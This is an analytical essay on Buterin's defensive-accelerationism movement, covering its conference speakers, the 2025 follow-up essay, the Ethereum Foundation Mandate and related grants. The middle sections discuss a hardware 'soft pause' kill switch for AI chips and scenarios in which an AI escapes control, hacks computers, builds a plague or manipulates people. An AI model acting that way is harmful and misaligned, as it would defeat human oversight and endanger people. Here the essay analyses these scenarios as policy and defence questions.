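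Crypto here includes blockchain projects, applied cryptography and prediction markets. Health includes neurotechnology, clean air and medical devices, and government includes bodies that a state owns or funds. The last row includes economists, farmers, open-source programmers and people the organisers gave too little information about to classify. Four slots are missing because they listed only a company or a title, not a person.

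Crypto is the largest group, with 28 percent of appearances, and health is not far behind. Even if all 28 unsorted appearances belonged to crypto people, crypto would reach only half. This is the best evidence that Buterin and his helpers could attract people from outside crypto, and it counts against the view that d/acc is the Ethereum community under a new name.

The sorting makes errors that both undercount and overcount crypto participants. Weisser counts under AI development because he spoke on decentralised AI, but his background in decentralised science is closer to crypto. Riley Wong is unsorted because "Emergent Research" could be many things, but had sat on a panel about encryption at Devcon in 2024. Benet counts as crypto, although both his talks were about the brain. Moving a handful of people either way would not change the order of the two largest groups by much, and the groups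 at the bottom of the table would still be small.

AI safety and AI policy were nearly absent, represented only by Mineault and Song. A generous count would add Chua, whose talk in Singapore was about AI safety, and a speaker in Berkeley who discussed "safe, governable robots", bringing the total to four out of 129. Judging by affiliations, nobody came from a think tank that works on AI law. The people from government were not regulators or legislators. Chua and Ong build technology for Singapore, Nicola Greco came from ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative research, and Chirag Sharma came from the innovation arm of Bhutan's state holding company. Tang, a diplomat and former minister, was the exception.

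The mix of speakers depended heavily on the host. Crypto people made up an eighth of the speakers at Berkeley and 44 percent in Buenos Aires. Between Bangkok and Buenos Aires, the health group shrank from twelve to three and the AI development group disappeared. The hardware row understates the shift in subject, because Kilbourn and several others who spoke about secure computing in Buenos Aires worked for crypto companies. Secure chips are part of cyber defence and protect hospitals as well as crypto wallets, but Ethereum companies also need them for their own products, so the series had moved closer to its hosts' everyday concerns.

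The agendas show who was invited to speak but not who attended. The organisers did not publish attendance figures with them, and the entry rules probably made the audiences less varied than the speakers. In Bangkok, MacIntyre spoke about pandemics to people who had bought tickets for an Ethereum conference. The Berkeley, Taipei and Singapore events did not require such a ticket, although the host in Taipei could turn people away.

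Agendas are also not a reliable record of who spoke. Before the Bangkok day, the organisers announced that Shayne of Polymarket, a prediction market, had confirmed, but he is not on the final schedule. An earlier version of the Buenos Aires programme from d/acc Day (2025) lists a different speaker for the talk on verifiable science and has no talk on regenerative farming. The table uses the later version, and the programme may have changed again on the day. Speaking at a d/acc day does not make someone a supporter either. Bjorn Low, for example, may only have wanted to talk about growing vegetables.

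### Support beyond Buterin

After Bangkok, the organisers began each event description with the words "Led by Vitalik Buterin". Among the other regulars, Tom Cirrito, who makes detectors for airborne germs, and Markus Haas, who makes an Ethereum phone, each spoke at three of the five days. A person using the name sudo hosted in Singapore and Buenos Aires. Apart from any organisation Buterin represents, the medical device maker Openwater took part most consistently, with a speaker at all five days.

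Continuity was otherwise weak. Ten of the 38 people who spoke in Bangkok came back, but only two of Berkeley's eighteen newcomers and one of Taipei's nineteen did. A travelling series is bound to have this problem, because speakers who live near one venue tend to skip the next. But the organisers were trying to forge alliances, and it is hard to tell from a single appearance whether a speaker was an ally or just a guest.

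Other people's use of the label without Buterin is a better test, and the clearest case came in 2025, before the Buenos Aires conference. In *D/acc Community Hub Proposal*, El Damaty, Nihal and Vidal (2025) asked the Devconnect team for a community hub, a space inside the venue that volunteers run for the length of the event. Shady El Damaty and Nanak Nihal had founded Holonym, a privacy project, and Angelica Vidal worked on culture and communication. Their hub would have carried on from a ten-day residency at Edge City Patagonia.

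The three adopted Buterin's four kinds of defence and added other subjects, including affordable housing and space exploration. They wanted participants to draw up "tech trees", maps of which defensive inventions depend on which others, and to test existing projects against d/acc's principles. That would have been more demanding than a day of ten-minute talks, but the sample programme was closer to a normal Ethereum event, with demonstrations of privacy tools, decentralised science and DAOs, which are organisations whose members govern them through blockchain votes.

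The Devconnect team rejected the proposal "as an independent topic this time", citing limited space. It saw "strong alignment" with a hub on pop-ups and permanent communities, and suggested that the three approach that hub's organisers.

Lack of space is a believable reason, but the limit was flexible. For Bangkok the year before, the conference team had planned nine hubs and made room for fourteen because the proposals were so good, according to Devcon's *RFP-13* (2026). The advice to join the pop-ups hub is more revealing, because it implies that the reviewers saw d/acc as part of the Zuzalu world rather than as a subject in its own right. At the same event, Buterin's d/acc day had a stage in front of the whole conference, while a proposal made without him could not get a room for about thirty people. Still, this was a single decision, and the team also had to weigh who was asking and what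 they planned to do, so it was not necessarily a verdict on the idea.

Buterin was again the draw at the most prominent event of 2026, *e/acc & d/acc* at Frontier Tower in San Francisco. Frontier Tower invited him to talk with Guillaume Verdon, known in e/acc as Beff Jezos. The event was full, with a waiting list. Of all the events with d/acc in the title, it put d/acc most directly in front of people who disagreed with it.

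a16z crypto published the recording on 25 March as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), and its parent firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published it again on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Buterin had answered one of the firm's co-founders in 2023. Both moderators had a stake in the argument. Eddy Lazzarin is chief technology officer of a16z crypto and has recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause", and Shaw Walters founded Eliza Labs.

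AI was the main subject, which had not been true of any earlier d/acc day. In its summary, a16z crypto describes d/acc as a call for "accelerating more carefully" to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. That is a fair account of Buterin's worry about AI, but it leaves out most of the agenda from Bangkok, where pandemics and identity took up far more time. The time marks give a rough idea of priorities. Of the 98 minutes, about eight went to whether AI should slow down and more than fourteen to crypto as a layer of trust between humans and AI. An AI policy audience would probably have wanted more time on the first topic than the second.

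Events that other people organised under the label were small. Twenty-four people signed up for the *d/acc Salon*, which Invisible Garden hosted with Rashmi V Abbigeri and Valley of the Commons, the Austrian pop-up. The salon was part of a series preparing for Devcon in India, and its hosts wanted to turn Buterin's philosophy into priorities and projects suited to India. Ten people went to a companion discussion, *Cosmolocal Road to Ethereum's Devcon India*. Its organisers, K is for Koss and three others, took the word "cosmolocal" from the idea that people should share knowledge worldwide and make things nearby. They worried that big international conferences leave nothing behind for the host city.

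These meetings matter more than their size suggests, because the hosts took up the label unprompted and tried to apply it to a particular country. But the hosts came from pop-up communities and planned around the Ethereum Foundation's calendar, so the salons are evidence that d/acc had followers besides Buterin, though not that it had spread outside his network.

The conference they were preparing for ran in Mumbai from 3 to 6 November 2026. No d/acc day seems to have taken place there, or anywhere else that year. Devcon's closing page highlights ten speakers, including Buterin and Tang, but does not mention a d/acc day. Virani's account, *Ethereum’s biggest gathering came to India for the first time*, does not mention one either. Virani reports that more than 5,000 people attended and that privacy was on everybody's mind.

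D/acc had no hub in Mumbai either. Devcon (2026) chose fourteen hubs from a record 32 proposals. The closest to d/acc were those on privacy, security, open source and decentralised science, and the ZuZone Hub, for founders of pop-up cities and permanent communities in the Zuzalu tradition. It would have been hard for a d/acc hub to qualify, because each hub had to centre on one specific topic connected to Ethereum, open-source software or the Ethereum Foundation's four core properties, and d/acc covers vaccines, chips and brain interfaces. It is also possible that nobody proposed one.

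Many of d/acc's subjects were on the programme without the label. In 2024 none of Devcon's ten tracks covered hardware or biology, so a speaker on open chips or clean air needed an event like Discovery Day. When Devcon's *RFP-14* asked the community what to add in 2026, it gave open hardware as an example and promised an expanded scope, including conversations about the future. The resulting wish list of talks never uses the word d/acc, but its "Open & Verifiable Stack" track was about how people can trust a device without trusting its manufacturer, which was also the question behind the Buenos Aires morning. Another track, "Futures Worth Building", invited talks on longevity, clean air and community biology laboratories.

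This could count as success, since the conference itself covered topics in 2026 that had needed a side room in 2024. But someone who came to Mumbai for a talk on open chips would have had no reason to learn that the subject was part of the same argument about defence as vaccines and Community Notes. Buterin's contribution was to link these subjects, and audiences encountered that link at the d/acc days.

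Neither the venue nor Buterin's schedule explains the gap. Devcon included FOSSASIA's *OpenTechSummit India* (2026), a one-day programme on open-source technology, on 5 November. Buterin was there too, and went on stage with Tang, who had spoken directly after him in Taipei.

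## The follow-up essay and its case for crypto

Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) came out on 5 January, seven weeks after the first d/acc day in Bangkok. In it he reviews the year since the original essay, answers an objection from AI safety researchers, and explains more fully than before what crypto has to do with vaccines and air filters.

Two of the readers named in the first essay were from AI safety. In the follow-up, he thanked only Liraz Siri and Janine Leger of Edge City by name, along with the Balvi volunteers. He may have shown his answer to AI safety researchers without listing them, but the acknowledgments lean towards people he knew from pop-ups and health funding.

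### The year in review

Buterin's list of progress includes open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify, growing recognition that indoor air affects health, imaging devices with open designs, and a breakout year for prediction markets. Some governments had also begun to use zero-knowledge proofs for identification. Hardly any of this progress depended on the d/acc label. Community Notes, which he also lists, was already running when he wrote the first essay, and 2024 was an American election year, which drew many people to prediction markets.

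He claimed less for the label itself, writing that people who had worked on these technologies for years were becoming aware of each other and that outsiders were noticing that "the same kinds of values that motivated Ethereum and crypto" could apply elsewhere. His main evidence was the day in Bangkok. He wrote that people from very different fields had become interested in each other's work there, which he thought was much harder to achieve than gathering a diverse group. He contrasted this interest with his boredom at the long operas he had to watch at school, which he knew he was supposed to appreciate. He concluded that d/acc seemed to be building a broad coalition, "and that alone shows the value of the idea".

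Buterin was judging his own event, and he wrote too soon to know whether the interest would last. Most of the speakers did not return for a later d/acc day. But he was probably right about the mood, since the blogger at the Berkeley day also enjoyed the unfamiliar machines.

Buterin illustrates the purpose of the technologies with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Prediction markets give a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases. Owners of pocket air testers download an update that lets them detect the new virus, and open-source instructions for making a vaccine are a few weeks away. At first most people do nothing. Someone with an immune condition uses a personal AI on their own device to find places with clean air. The AI draws on readings from thousands of strangers, and cryptography protects their privacy. Air filters have already cut transmission, and the outbreak ends within two months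 when about 60 percent of people wear a mask if a tester beeps and stay home if they test positive.

Nobody in this story gives an order. Crypto developers have worked heavily on two of the tools, prediction markets and zero-knowledge proofs. The filters and testers, which have no particular connection to crypto, do more to end the outbreak.

### Taking d/acc apart

Buterin explains what he means by d/acc by removing one part at a time. Without defence, it becomes a decentralised version of e/acc. He knows of people who hold this view, some of whom call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". Others are more moderate enthusiasts for decentralised AI who, he thinks, pay too little attention to defence. He grants that spreading technology widely may stop one group from ruling everyone. But he argues that where attacking is easier than defending, people either live with a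 constant risk of catastrophe or accept protection from somebody who then stays in charge permanently. Decentralised AI could also leave humans collectively with less power than AIs.

These borrowers make the social base harder to measure, because a count of everyone who uses the term d/acc would include people who reject half of what Buterin means by it.

Without decentralization, d/acc becomes safety through central control. Buterin's extreme example is a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously records them for machines to check. A milder example is the secrecy of companies that make food and vaccines. He objects that the people in control are often the source of the danger. He says that Covid may have come from government-funded research, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus travels through the air.

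The alternative to acceleration is trying to slow technology down. Buterin thinks that delay does too much harm and that a slowdown cannot last outside a totalitarian world, because whoever cheats most will get ahead. He accepts that slowing down can work for a while, as it has with the spread of nuclear weapons, and he relies on this point later in the essay when he proposes a slowdown of his own.

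He also added an axis to his 2023 chart of defensive technologies, running from "survive" to "thrive". The first essay included hopeful ideas, such as brain-computer interfaces and pol.is, but he felt they were disconnected from the argument about defence. He now argues that the same research tends to serve both goals. For instance, if viruses that linger in the body turn out to cause Alzheimer's disease as well as long Covid, learning to clear them could be the key to ageing. Solar panels and batteries can power economic growth and also make a community harder to cut off.

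The new axis gives tools for cooperation their own category, so Buterin no longer has to stretch the definition of defence to include them. But it also makes d/acc less useful for choosing between projects. d/acc originally called for building some things ahead of others, and if helping people thrive is enough to qualify, most useful inventions will.

### The objection about time

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. They thought building defences would be a fine plan if strong AI were half a century away, but that on this shorter timeline defenders could not finish in time. Governments would therefore also have to slow the dangerous work, with rules that might upset powerful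 people. Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered no strategy for this beyond "vague appeals".

His answer assumed what he called the least convenient world, in which AI risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away. He was not predicting that world, since elsewhere in the essay he said superintelligence could be five or fifty years away.

Buterin first gave two reasons to be wary of AI laws. SB-1047, a Californian bill, would have required safety testing of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made developers liable if they took too little care. Many people called it a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed because it covered only the most powerful models, but he thought its thresholds were already becoming outdated. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for only $6 million, and in newer models more of the cost came from running them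 than from training them. His other reason was that militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from such laws.

Buterin's first proposal was liability, which lets people who suffer damage sue whoever is responsible. It needs no threshold, so it does not go out of date in the same way. He considered four groups who might have to pay.

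Buterin first considers making users liable, because they decide what the AI does. People who expect to pay for an AI's mistakes will want one that follows instructions closely. Companies would then have a reason to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of AI that acts on its own. They would also have less reason to keep their models secret or check every customer's identity. One objection is that a user may be poor or anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, so companies would still need to reassure their customers. But he accepts that somebody with money has to bear part of the risk.

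The next two groups are deployers, who offer a model as a service, and developers, who build it. Liability is harder to apply when anyone can download and alter a model, but Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed. He describes the rule as a "tax" on control. People may build things they do not control, but if they keep control, the law can require them to use a fifth of it for public purposes. This would favour open models over closed ones, which fits Buterin's values better than those of people who fear what attackers could do with an open model.

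Buterin's most original suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines on its way to causing a catastrophe, the laboratory would owe part of the damages. Owners of computer networks and laboratories would therefore have a reason to secure them in advance, and the government would not have to choose the technology. He considers this very friendly to d/acc, and it is the clearest case of a law that would create paying customers for defence. It would also penalise the victims of break-ins, including small organisations that cannot judge whether their software is safe.

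Buterin concedes that liability does not restrain militaries or others above the law. It is also of little use after the worst disasters, when there may be nobody left to sue. It would work mainly after smaller accidents, when it could lead companies and equipment owners to take more care before a large one happens.

### How the soft pause would work

Buterin would go beyond liability only if he became convinced that it was not enough. He would then want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

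Buterin mentions that governments could require owners to register their hardware and prove where it is, but he prefers a control built into the hardware itself. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

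Suppose one of the three bodies sees signs that an AI system is escaping control and refuses to sign, while the other two sign as usual. All three signatures are required, so each machine stops at the end of the week already authorised. Within about seven days, every industrial machine with the chip is idle, including those belonging to governments that wanted to carry on. Nobody has to raid a data centre or win a vote. The pause ends only when the body that refused decides to sign, because the other two cannot overrule it.

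The same signatures work on every machine, so a body that refuses to sign cannot stop one country's machines and spare another's. But the three bodies could secretly give their signatures to a favoured army. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that the hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. This optional step is the only part of the design that involves a blockchain.

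Because the scheme requires all three signatures, any one body that sees a danger can force a pause without persuading another. But this also gives each body a veto over the world's AI industry. One of them could demand concessions in return for signing, or hackers could knock its systems offline and stop data centres everywhere. One advantage, Buterin argues, is that the ability to pause would do developers little harm by itself. That is true only if everyone trusts the three bodies not to use it lightly, and in 2023 he doubted that people would trust an international body to build superintelligence.

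He gives several other reasons to prefer a hardware lock. The quality of AI has depended on computing power through several generations of technology, so a limit on hardware should stay useful longer than a limit on training costs. Inspectors could check machines at random. Going online every week for a signature would be so annoying that people would resist extending the scheme to their laptops. And because the machine itself enforces the rule, a government would find it hard to exempt its own military.

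Buterin contrasts this with the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to race to a decisive lead in AI and then make China accept limits on its own systems. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally. His soft pause would still need an agreement between the two countries, because somebody has to get every important chip maker to install the lock, and Buterin had just argued that whoever cheats gets ahead. A later proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group also depends on a joint American and Chinese regime for AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

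Buterin calls liability and the soft pause "temporary stopgaps". He thinks that five years from now a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, and the lock would not affect laptops. A pause of one or two years would end before laptops caught up, but a permanent one would fail. The lock is also a weaker answer to short timelines because manufacturers would fit it to new hardware. A pause could not remove 90 percent of the world's computing power until most older machines had gone out of use or become insignificant. Preparing for a pause could take much of the five years that he had assumed were left.

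The delay would give people time to finish the defences. Buterin lists ways an AI might take over and matches each to a kind of defence. Cyber defence would protect against an AI hacking our computers, biological defence against it creating a super-plague, and information defence against it persuading us to trust it or to distrust each other. This answers the AI safety objection better than the 2023 essay did, because regulation and technology now have separate roles. It does not settle whether defences would hold against a superintelligence. If one group's AIs were far ahead of all the others, they would probably also be designing the vaccines and security software, and hostile AIs could do this badly. Buterin's approach works best when many groups have AI of roughly similar ability.

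Buterin returned to the problem six months later in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). The essay addresses a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads to utopia or annihilation by 2030. His counterarguments again relied largely on defensive technology.

Buterin has since said more plainly that going slower would help. On 8 November 2026 he wrote that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good", and that he could make the case without "doomer arguments" (Frances 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*). He expected better algorithms to let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, so the delay would be short. He argued that the world needs that time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological threats.

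In October, Buterin had praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced hacking abilities out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. In iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he distinguishes limits on what a model can be used for from limits on who may use it, and considers the second kind far worse. The soft pause also avoids limiting who may use AI, since it would stop everyone's machines at once.

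This part of d/acc has not always reached crypto audiences. After the Devconnect conference in Buenos Aires, the wallet company imToken told its customers that d/acc is "not about hitting the brakes". That is a fair summary of the 2023 essay, but by then Buterin had also proposed a way to slow AI development.

### Four links to crypto

Buterin acknowledges that biosecurity, brain interfaces and tools for public debate are far from what "a crypto person normally talks about", but he names four links between crypto and d/acc. He also sees a shared interest in ways of funding public goods, such as quadratic funding and his newer "deep funding".

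The most general link between crypto and d/acc is shared values. Buterin describes d/acc as an extension of crypto's commitment to decentralization, censorship resistance and an open global economy. That helps explain why Ethereum people took to it quickly, but only some people in crypto hold those values. Fortune (2026) distinguishes a core community that believes passionately in decentralization from many recent arrivals who only want to make money. BlackRock and JPMorgan Chase have also launched assets on blockchains, and neither firm needs d/acc to do so. Crypto's values also don't include a preference for defence over attack. A person can want everything decentralized and still ignore the balance between the two, as do the people who call themselves d/acc and work on "OFFENSE".

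Buterin also argues that crypto communities are natural early users of tools that work only when a whole group adopts them. He says much of information and biological defence depends on such tools. In his view, crypto communities can test them because they meet often, online and in person, and do things that have real consequences.

His example is Cursive, an app that helped people at Edge City in Chiang Mai find interests they had in common without revealing their other interests. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Zupass had a similar trial at Zuzalu. But both apps are for people attending events, and testing such an app is much easier than keeping a building's air clean for years. The communities in Casey's study of Frontier Tower did not take the opportunity to test blockchain-based governance.

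Buterin's claim about the meetings is better supported than his claim about the testing. Ethereum people were already holding conferences and pop-ups, and regularly inviting their friends, before the term "d/acc" existed. Those gatherings gave d/acc an audience with little extra effort, which explains much of how it spread.

The third link is that crypto has produced tools d/acc can use. Zero-knowledge proofs protect privacy, many of the largest prediction markets run on blockchains, and Buterin hopes blockchains will support social networks and forms of government that are harder for one party to control. These tools are a good reason to invite cryptographers to a d/acc day, but they do not explain why cryptographers formed so much of the movement, because people can adopt a tool without joining its makers. For example, a government can put zero-knowledge proofs in its identity cards even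 if its officials have never heard of d/acc.

Shared needs better explain the Ethereum community's support for defensive accelerationism. Ethereum's developers want formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, because a single flaw in a smart contract can let a thief drain its funds. They want secure hardware for similar reasons. The same work would protect hospitals and power stations from human and AI hackers.

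By September 2026 Buterin thought that AI would make this practical. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* gives his reasoning. An AI that can prove the hardest theorems can also prove that a complicated program is secure. The hard part is defining "secure", because a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something. Developers would also have to verify whole programs, including the parts they had not considered critical. He said that Ethereum would do this over the next few years, and that blockchains seeking both scale and privacy had no future without it. Almost 90 percent of his wealth was in crypto.

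Ethereum companies therefore have a commercial reason to work on one part of d/acc, whatever they think of the philosophy. That fits the morning spent on secure hardware and private computing in Buenos Aires. They have no such reason to pay for vaccines, and health got much less attention that day than it had in Bangkok.

The four links Buterin lists would exist even if someone else had written the essays. Effective altruists also have shared values, frequent meetings and an interest in unusual projects, but the d/acc days developed mostly alongside Ethereum conferences, at Buterin's invitation. His standing in the Ethereum community explains at least as much of the social base as any of the four links.

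### From d/acc to "sanctuary technologies"

In February 2026 Anatoly Yakovenko, co-founder of the rival blockchain Solana, suggested that Buterin should "work on AGI". Crypto News Navigator described Buterin's reply as an argument that Ethereum and his approach to AGI share a philosophy. According to Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, an unsigned summary of the post, Buterin appreciated the compliment but disliked the phrase. To him it meant doing what someone else would do two months later anyway, but with yourself at the top. He wanted to choose a direction for AI in which people keep their freedom and the world does not blow up. One way it could blow up is if attack outpaces defence, and for that risk he pointed back to the four kinds of defence in d/acc.

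Buterin then described four things Ethereum could contribute. People could use AI privately, by running models on their own computers or paying for remote ones without revealing who they are. AI programs from different makers could hire each other and settle disputes through Ethereum, so that one company would not have to run them all. A personal AI could check transactions and code that its owner would never have time to read. Finally, AI could help with voting systems and markets that demand more attention than people can give.

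Buterin noted that all of these fit d/acc's aims of spreading power and strengthening defence. However, they apply those aims only to AI and Ethereum, which leaves little for a vaccine researcher to do. They are this narrow partly because he was answering a question about where he should put his own effort.

Buterin took a broader view a few weeks later. Blockchain Commons, a group that works on digital identity, traces the term "sanctuary technologies" to a post he wrote on 3 March. People had been telling him that they feared war, surveillance and corporate power, and that Ethereum was doing little to help people harmed by them. He named Starlink, AI models that people can run themselves, the messaging app Signal, and Community Notes as liberating technologies. None of them depends on Ethereum, and two had been among his examples of defence in 2023.

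Buterin proposed that Ethereum should become part of an ecosystem of free, open-source tools that help people live, work and cooperate despite outside pressure. He called the aim "de-totalization", or preventing the winner of any power struggle from gaining total control over everyone else. He rejected both the advice that Ethereum should stick to finance and the hope that it could fix the world.

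In January 2025 Buterin described d/acc as crypto's values spreading to other technologies. In March 2026 he took a broader view, describing Ethereum as one project among many, with allies outside crypto and work to do on operating systems, hardware and even biological security. But he did not use the word d/acc, and he applied a different test. The test for d/acc is whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers, while the test for a sanctuary technology is whether people can keep using it when someone powerful wants them to stop. An air filter, for example, does well on the first test, but the second has little to do with it.

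Ten days later the Ethereum Foundation adopted much of this language in its Mandate. *The Promise of Ethereum* (2026) introduces the Mandate as mainly for the Foundation itself, but also as a message for "the broader field of technology". In the Mandate, the Foundation endorses the "differential and open source promotion of 'defense'", d/acc's central principle, without naming d/acc. It traces the principle to the Mohists, ancient Chinese thinkers who wrote manuals on defending a city against ladders, tunnels and floods and distributed them widely. They believed that shifting the balance towards defence would reduce suffering. The Mohists also took sides in wars, which the Foundation says it will not do, and it compares its own role to writing the manuals.

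The Foundation regards people working on privacy and cryptography as its closest collaborators and those working on open chips as neighbours. It describes its friends in clean air, health and sustainable farming as "on the horizon", and trusts them to build "without asking first". It would rather work with people in other fields who share its principles than with people in crypto who do not. But it limits itself to critical tasks that nobody else will reliably do, and its examples are nearly all about Ethereum. It therefore offered d/acc's health researchers goodwill but no programme of work.

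The soft pause fits even less well. The Foundation requires its own work to function without "centralized intermediaries or kill switches". A chip that stops unless three international bodies approve has a kill switch, and those bodies are centralized intermediaries. Buterin can consistently want a kill switch for AI hardware and not for Ethereum, and he has not dropped the subject. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (May 2026) discussed sanctuary technology and the risk of relying too much on AI. By December he was calling for international oversight of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). But a reader of the Mandate alone would not guess that d/acc's author had proposed a way to shut down most of the world's AI hardware.

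Crypto people argued about the Mandate more than about d/acc. In *Is the EF Mandate What Ethereum Needs?*, Capozzalo and Russo (2026) described a split between cypherpunks, who welcomed a return to first principles, and pragmatists, who saw a turn towards idealism just as large institutions were arriving. Capozzalo and Russo leaned towards the cypherpunks but wanted the Foundation to also prioritise usability and scalability, since a system that is too slow or too hard to use may become irrelevant.

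Many pragmatists thought the Foundation was reversing the course it had taken under Tomasz Stanczak, who had just left as co-executive director. He had been due to speak at the d/acc week in Chiang Mai, so being interested in d/acc did not mean siding with the idealists. The pragmatists wanted more attention to applications and competition with Solana, and would presumably have seen clean air as another distraction.

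Christopher Allen of Blockchain Commons, who introduced the term "self-sovereign identity" in 2016, criticised the idea from the other side. He welcomed the Mandate but thought Buterin had set a goal without an architecture for reaching it. One corporation owns Starlink, and whoever controls it could change their mind, while Signal requires a phone number. Allen wanted developers to check each candidate against engineering rules, such as a requirement that it work without outside dependencies. His criticism also applies to the 2023 essay, in which Buterin used Starlink as an example of resilient infrastructure. Allen also worried that the Foundation's resolve would not outlast the people who expressed it, since its executive leadership had changed twice in a year.

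By June the Foundation was also smaller. The Ethereum Foundation's *The EF's new structure* (2026) announced the end of a reorganisation meant partly to carry out the Mandate, which left it with 54 fewer staff, a cut of roughly 20 percent. The Foundation could not take on vaccines and air filters, and the people working on them had to look elsewhere for money.

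## Grants and other money

Buterin was funding defensive technology before he had a name for it, and he still provides by far the most money for d/acc's aims. No large grant seems to carry the name. Some of the money has funded the same kinds of work without the d/acc label, and some is connected to d/acc only through the people who gave or received it.

### Health grants from a joke currency

Balvi's money came from Buterin's Shiba Inu windfall, part of which he had first given to CryptoRelief, a Covid relief fund in India. CryptoRelief had trouble spending it within the rules. *Vitalik creates USD100m org to fund covid science and relief*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes Buterin's announcement that CryptoRelief was sending back $100 million. BetaKit's *Vitalik Buterin fund gives financial booster shot to doctor's startup* describes the returned money as Bitcoin, probably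 by mistake. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, came from the same windfall.

Buterin co-founded Balvi to spend the $100 million on Covid projects that were riskier than CryptoRelief's but might do more good. He listed vaccines, air filtration, ventilation and testing, which he would later count as biological defence. In April 2022 Balvi gave $3 million to the Patient-Led Research Collaborative, a group of long Covid patients who study their own disease. The group set aside $2 million for a biomedical research fund led by patients, according to its *Balvi Funding Press Release* (2022).

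That September, Balvi put an initial $15 million into a research initiative with scientists from Harvard, Stanford, Yale and elsewhere, who first wanted to find out whether people with long Covid still have the virus in their bodies (Cyprus Mail, *Top scientists join forces to study leading theory behind long COVID*, 2022). Smaller projects included a pandemic detection tool at the University of New South Wales and a start-up that assesses the risk of airborne infection, according to BetaKit. Buterin later promised another $10 million of his own (Blockworks, *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*). On 1 November 2023, the PolyBio Research Foundation (2023) announced $15 million from Kanro, another of Buterin's science funds, for more research and clinical trials on whether lingering virus causes long Covid.

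The PolyBio gift came 26 days before the d/acc essay, so none of these grants could have been labelled d/acc. Most recipients were patients and university scientists, and taking an Ethereum founder's money did not make them part of the Ethereum community. But Buterin already knew people in the field when he began organising d/acc days, which probably helps explain why the second-largest group of speakers came from health and biology.

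### Ether for open hardware and software

In early 2026 Buterin made a commitment of similar size to the digital side of d/acc. He withdrew 16,384 ether to support open, secure and verifiable software and hardware, according to Value The Markets' *Vitalik Buterin's Recent ETH Sales*. Miller's *Vitalik Buterin Sells ETH to Fund Ecosystem Initiatives* (2026) reported that by 26 February Buterin had sold 17,196 ether for about $35 million, more than he had planned. The sales support the reported size of the pledge, but they are not evidence that any particular project had been paid.

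Buterin gave Vensa as an example of what he had in mind. Vensa aims to make open silicon commercially viable, at least for devices where security matters most. Buterin did not say how much of the ether, if any, Vensa would receive. Its aim fits the d/acc category of cyber defence, and Buterin had already given a talk on open silicon at the Singapore day.

He explained why open chips are difficult in *A Shallow Dive into Open-source Chip Design*, an essay summarised in CoinGape's *Vitalik Warns Hardware Security Cannot Be Verified Without Open-Source Physical Chip Designs*. Engineers describe a chip's logic in a language such as Verilog. If they publish that code, other people can build an equivalent chip, but buyers cannot use it to check a finished one. To do that, buyers need the layout files, which record the shapes on each layer of silicon, and a way to compare them with the chip. Advanced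 chip factories keep much of the relevant information secret.

Attackers have added parts to hardware wallets, the devices that protect people's crypto holdings, before the wallets went on sale. Such a part can transmit the owner's recovery phrase, and anyone with that phrase can take everything in the wallet. Buterin expects specialist auditors, journalists and civil groups to do most of the inspecting, by infrared imaging or sometimes by taking a chip apart.

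He names about 25 nanometres as a feasible long-term goal for open manufacturing. Such chips would be too slow for demanding AI work but good enough for wallets and many other devices. Today's open processes are coarser, and the manufacturer SkyWater still calls its own an experimental preview. Thirty-five million dollars could pay for a lot of design and auditing but not for a modern chip factory, so the plan also depends on manufacturers being willing to open their processes.

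### How quadratic funding works

Buterin and his advisers choose who receives the health money, and presumably the hardware money too. He has long wanted a less personal method, and in his 2025 essay he argued that d/acc needs one because avoiding central control rules out many ordinary ways of making money. He thinks the public trusts the leading vaccines, brain interfaces and anti-ageing medicines less because they are proprietary. He was answering Nielsen, who had asked how anyone would pay for defensive public goods.

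Quadratic funding, the method behind Gitcoin Grants, is the best known. To work out a project's share of the matching fund, the organisers take the square root of each gift, add up the roots, square the total and subtract the gifts themselves:

match ∝ (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)² − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Suppose 100 people give $1 each to a project. The square roots of their gifts add up to 100, which squares to 10,000, and subtracting the $100 in gifts leaves 9,900. If one person gives $100 to another project, the square root is 10, which squares to 100, and subtracting the gift leaves nothing, so only the first project gets a match.

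The matching fund is rarely large enough to pay these amounts in full, so projects share it in proportion to them. Suppose another project receives four gifts of $25. The square roots of the gifts add up to 20, which squares to 400, and subtracting the $100 in gifts leaves 300. If that project shares a $1,000 fund with the one that had 100 donors, it gets about $29 and the other gets about $971.

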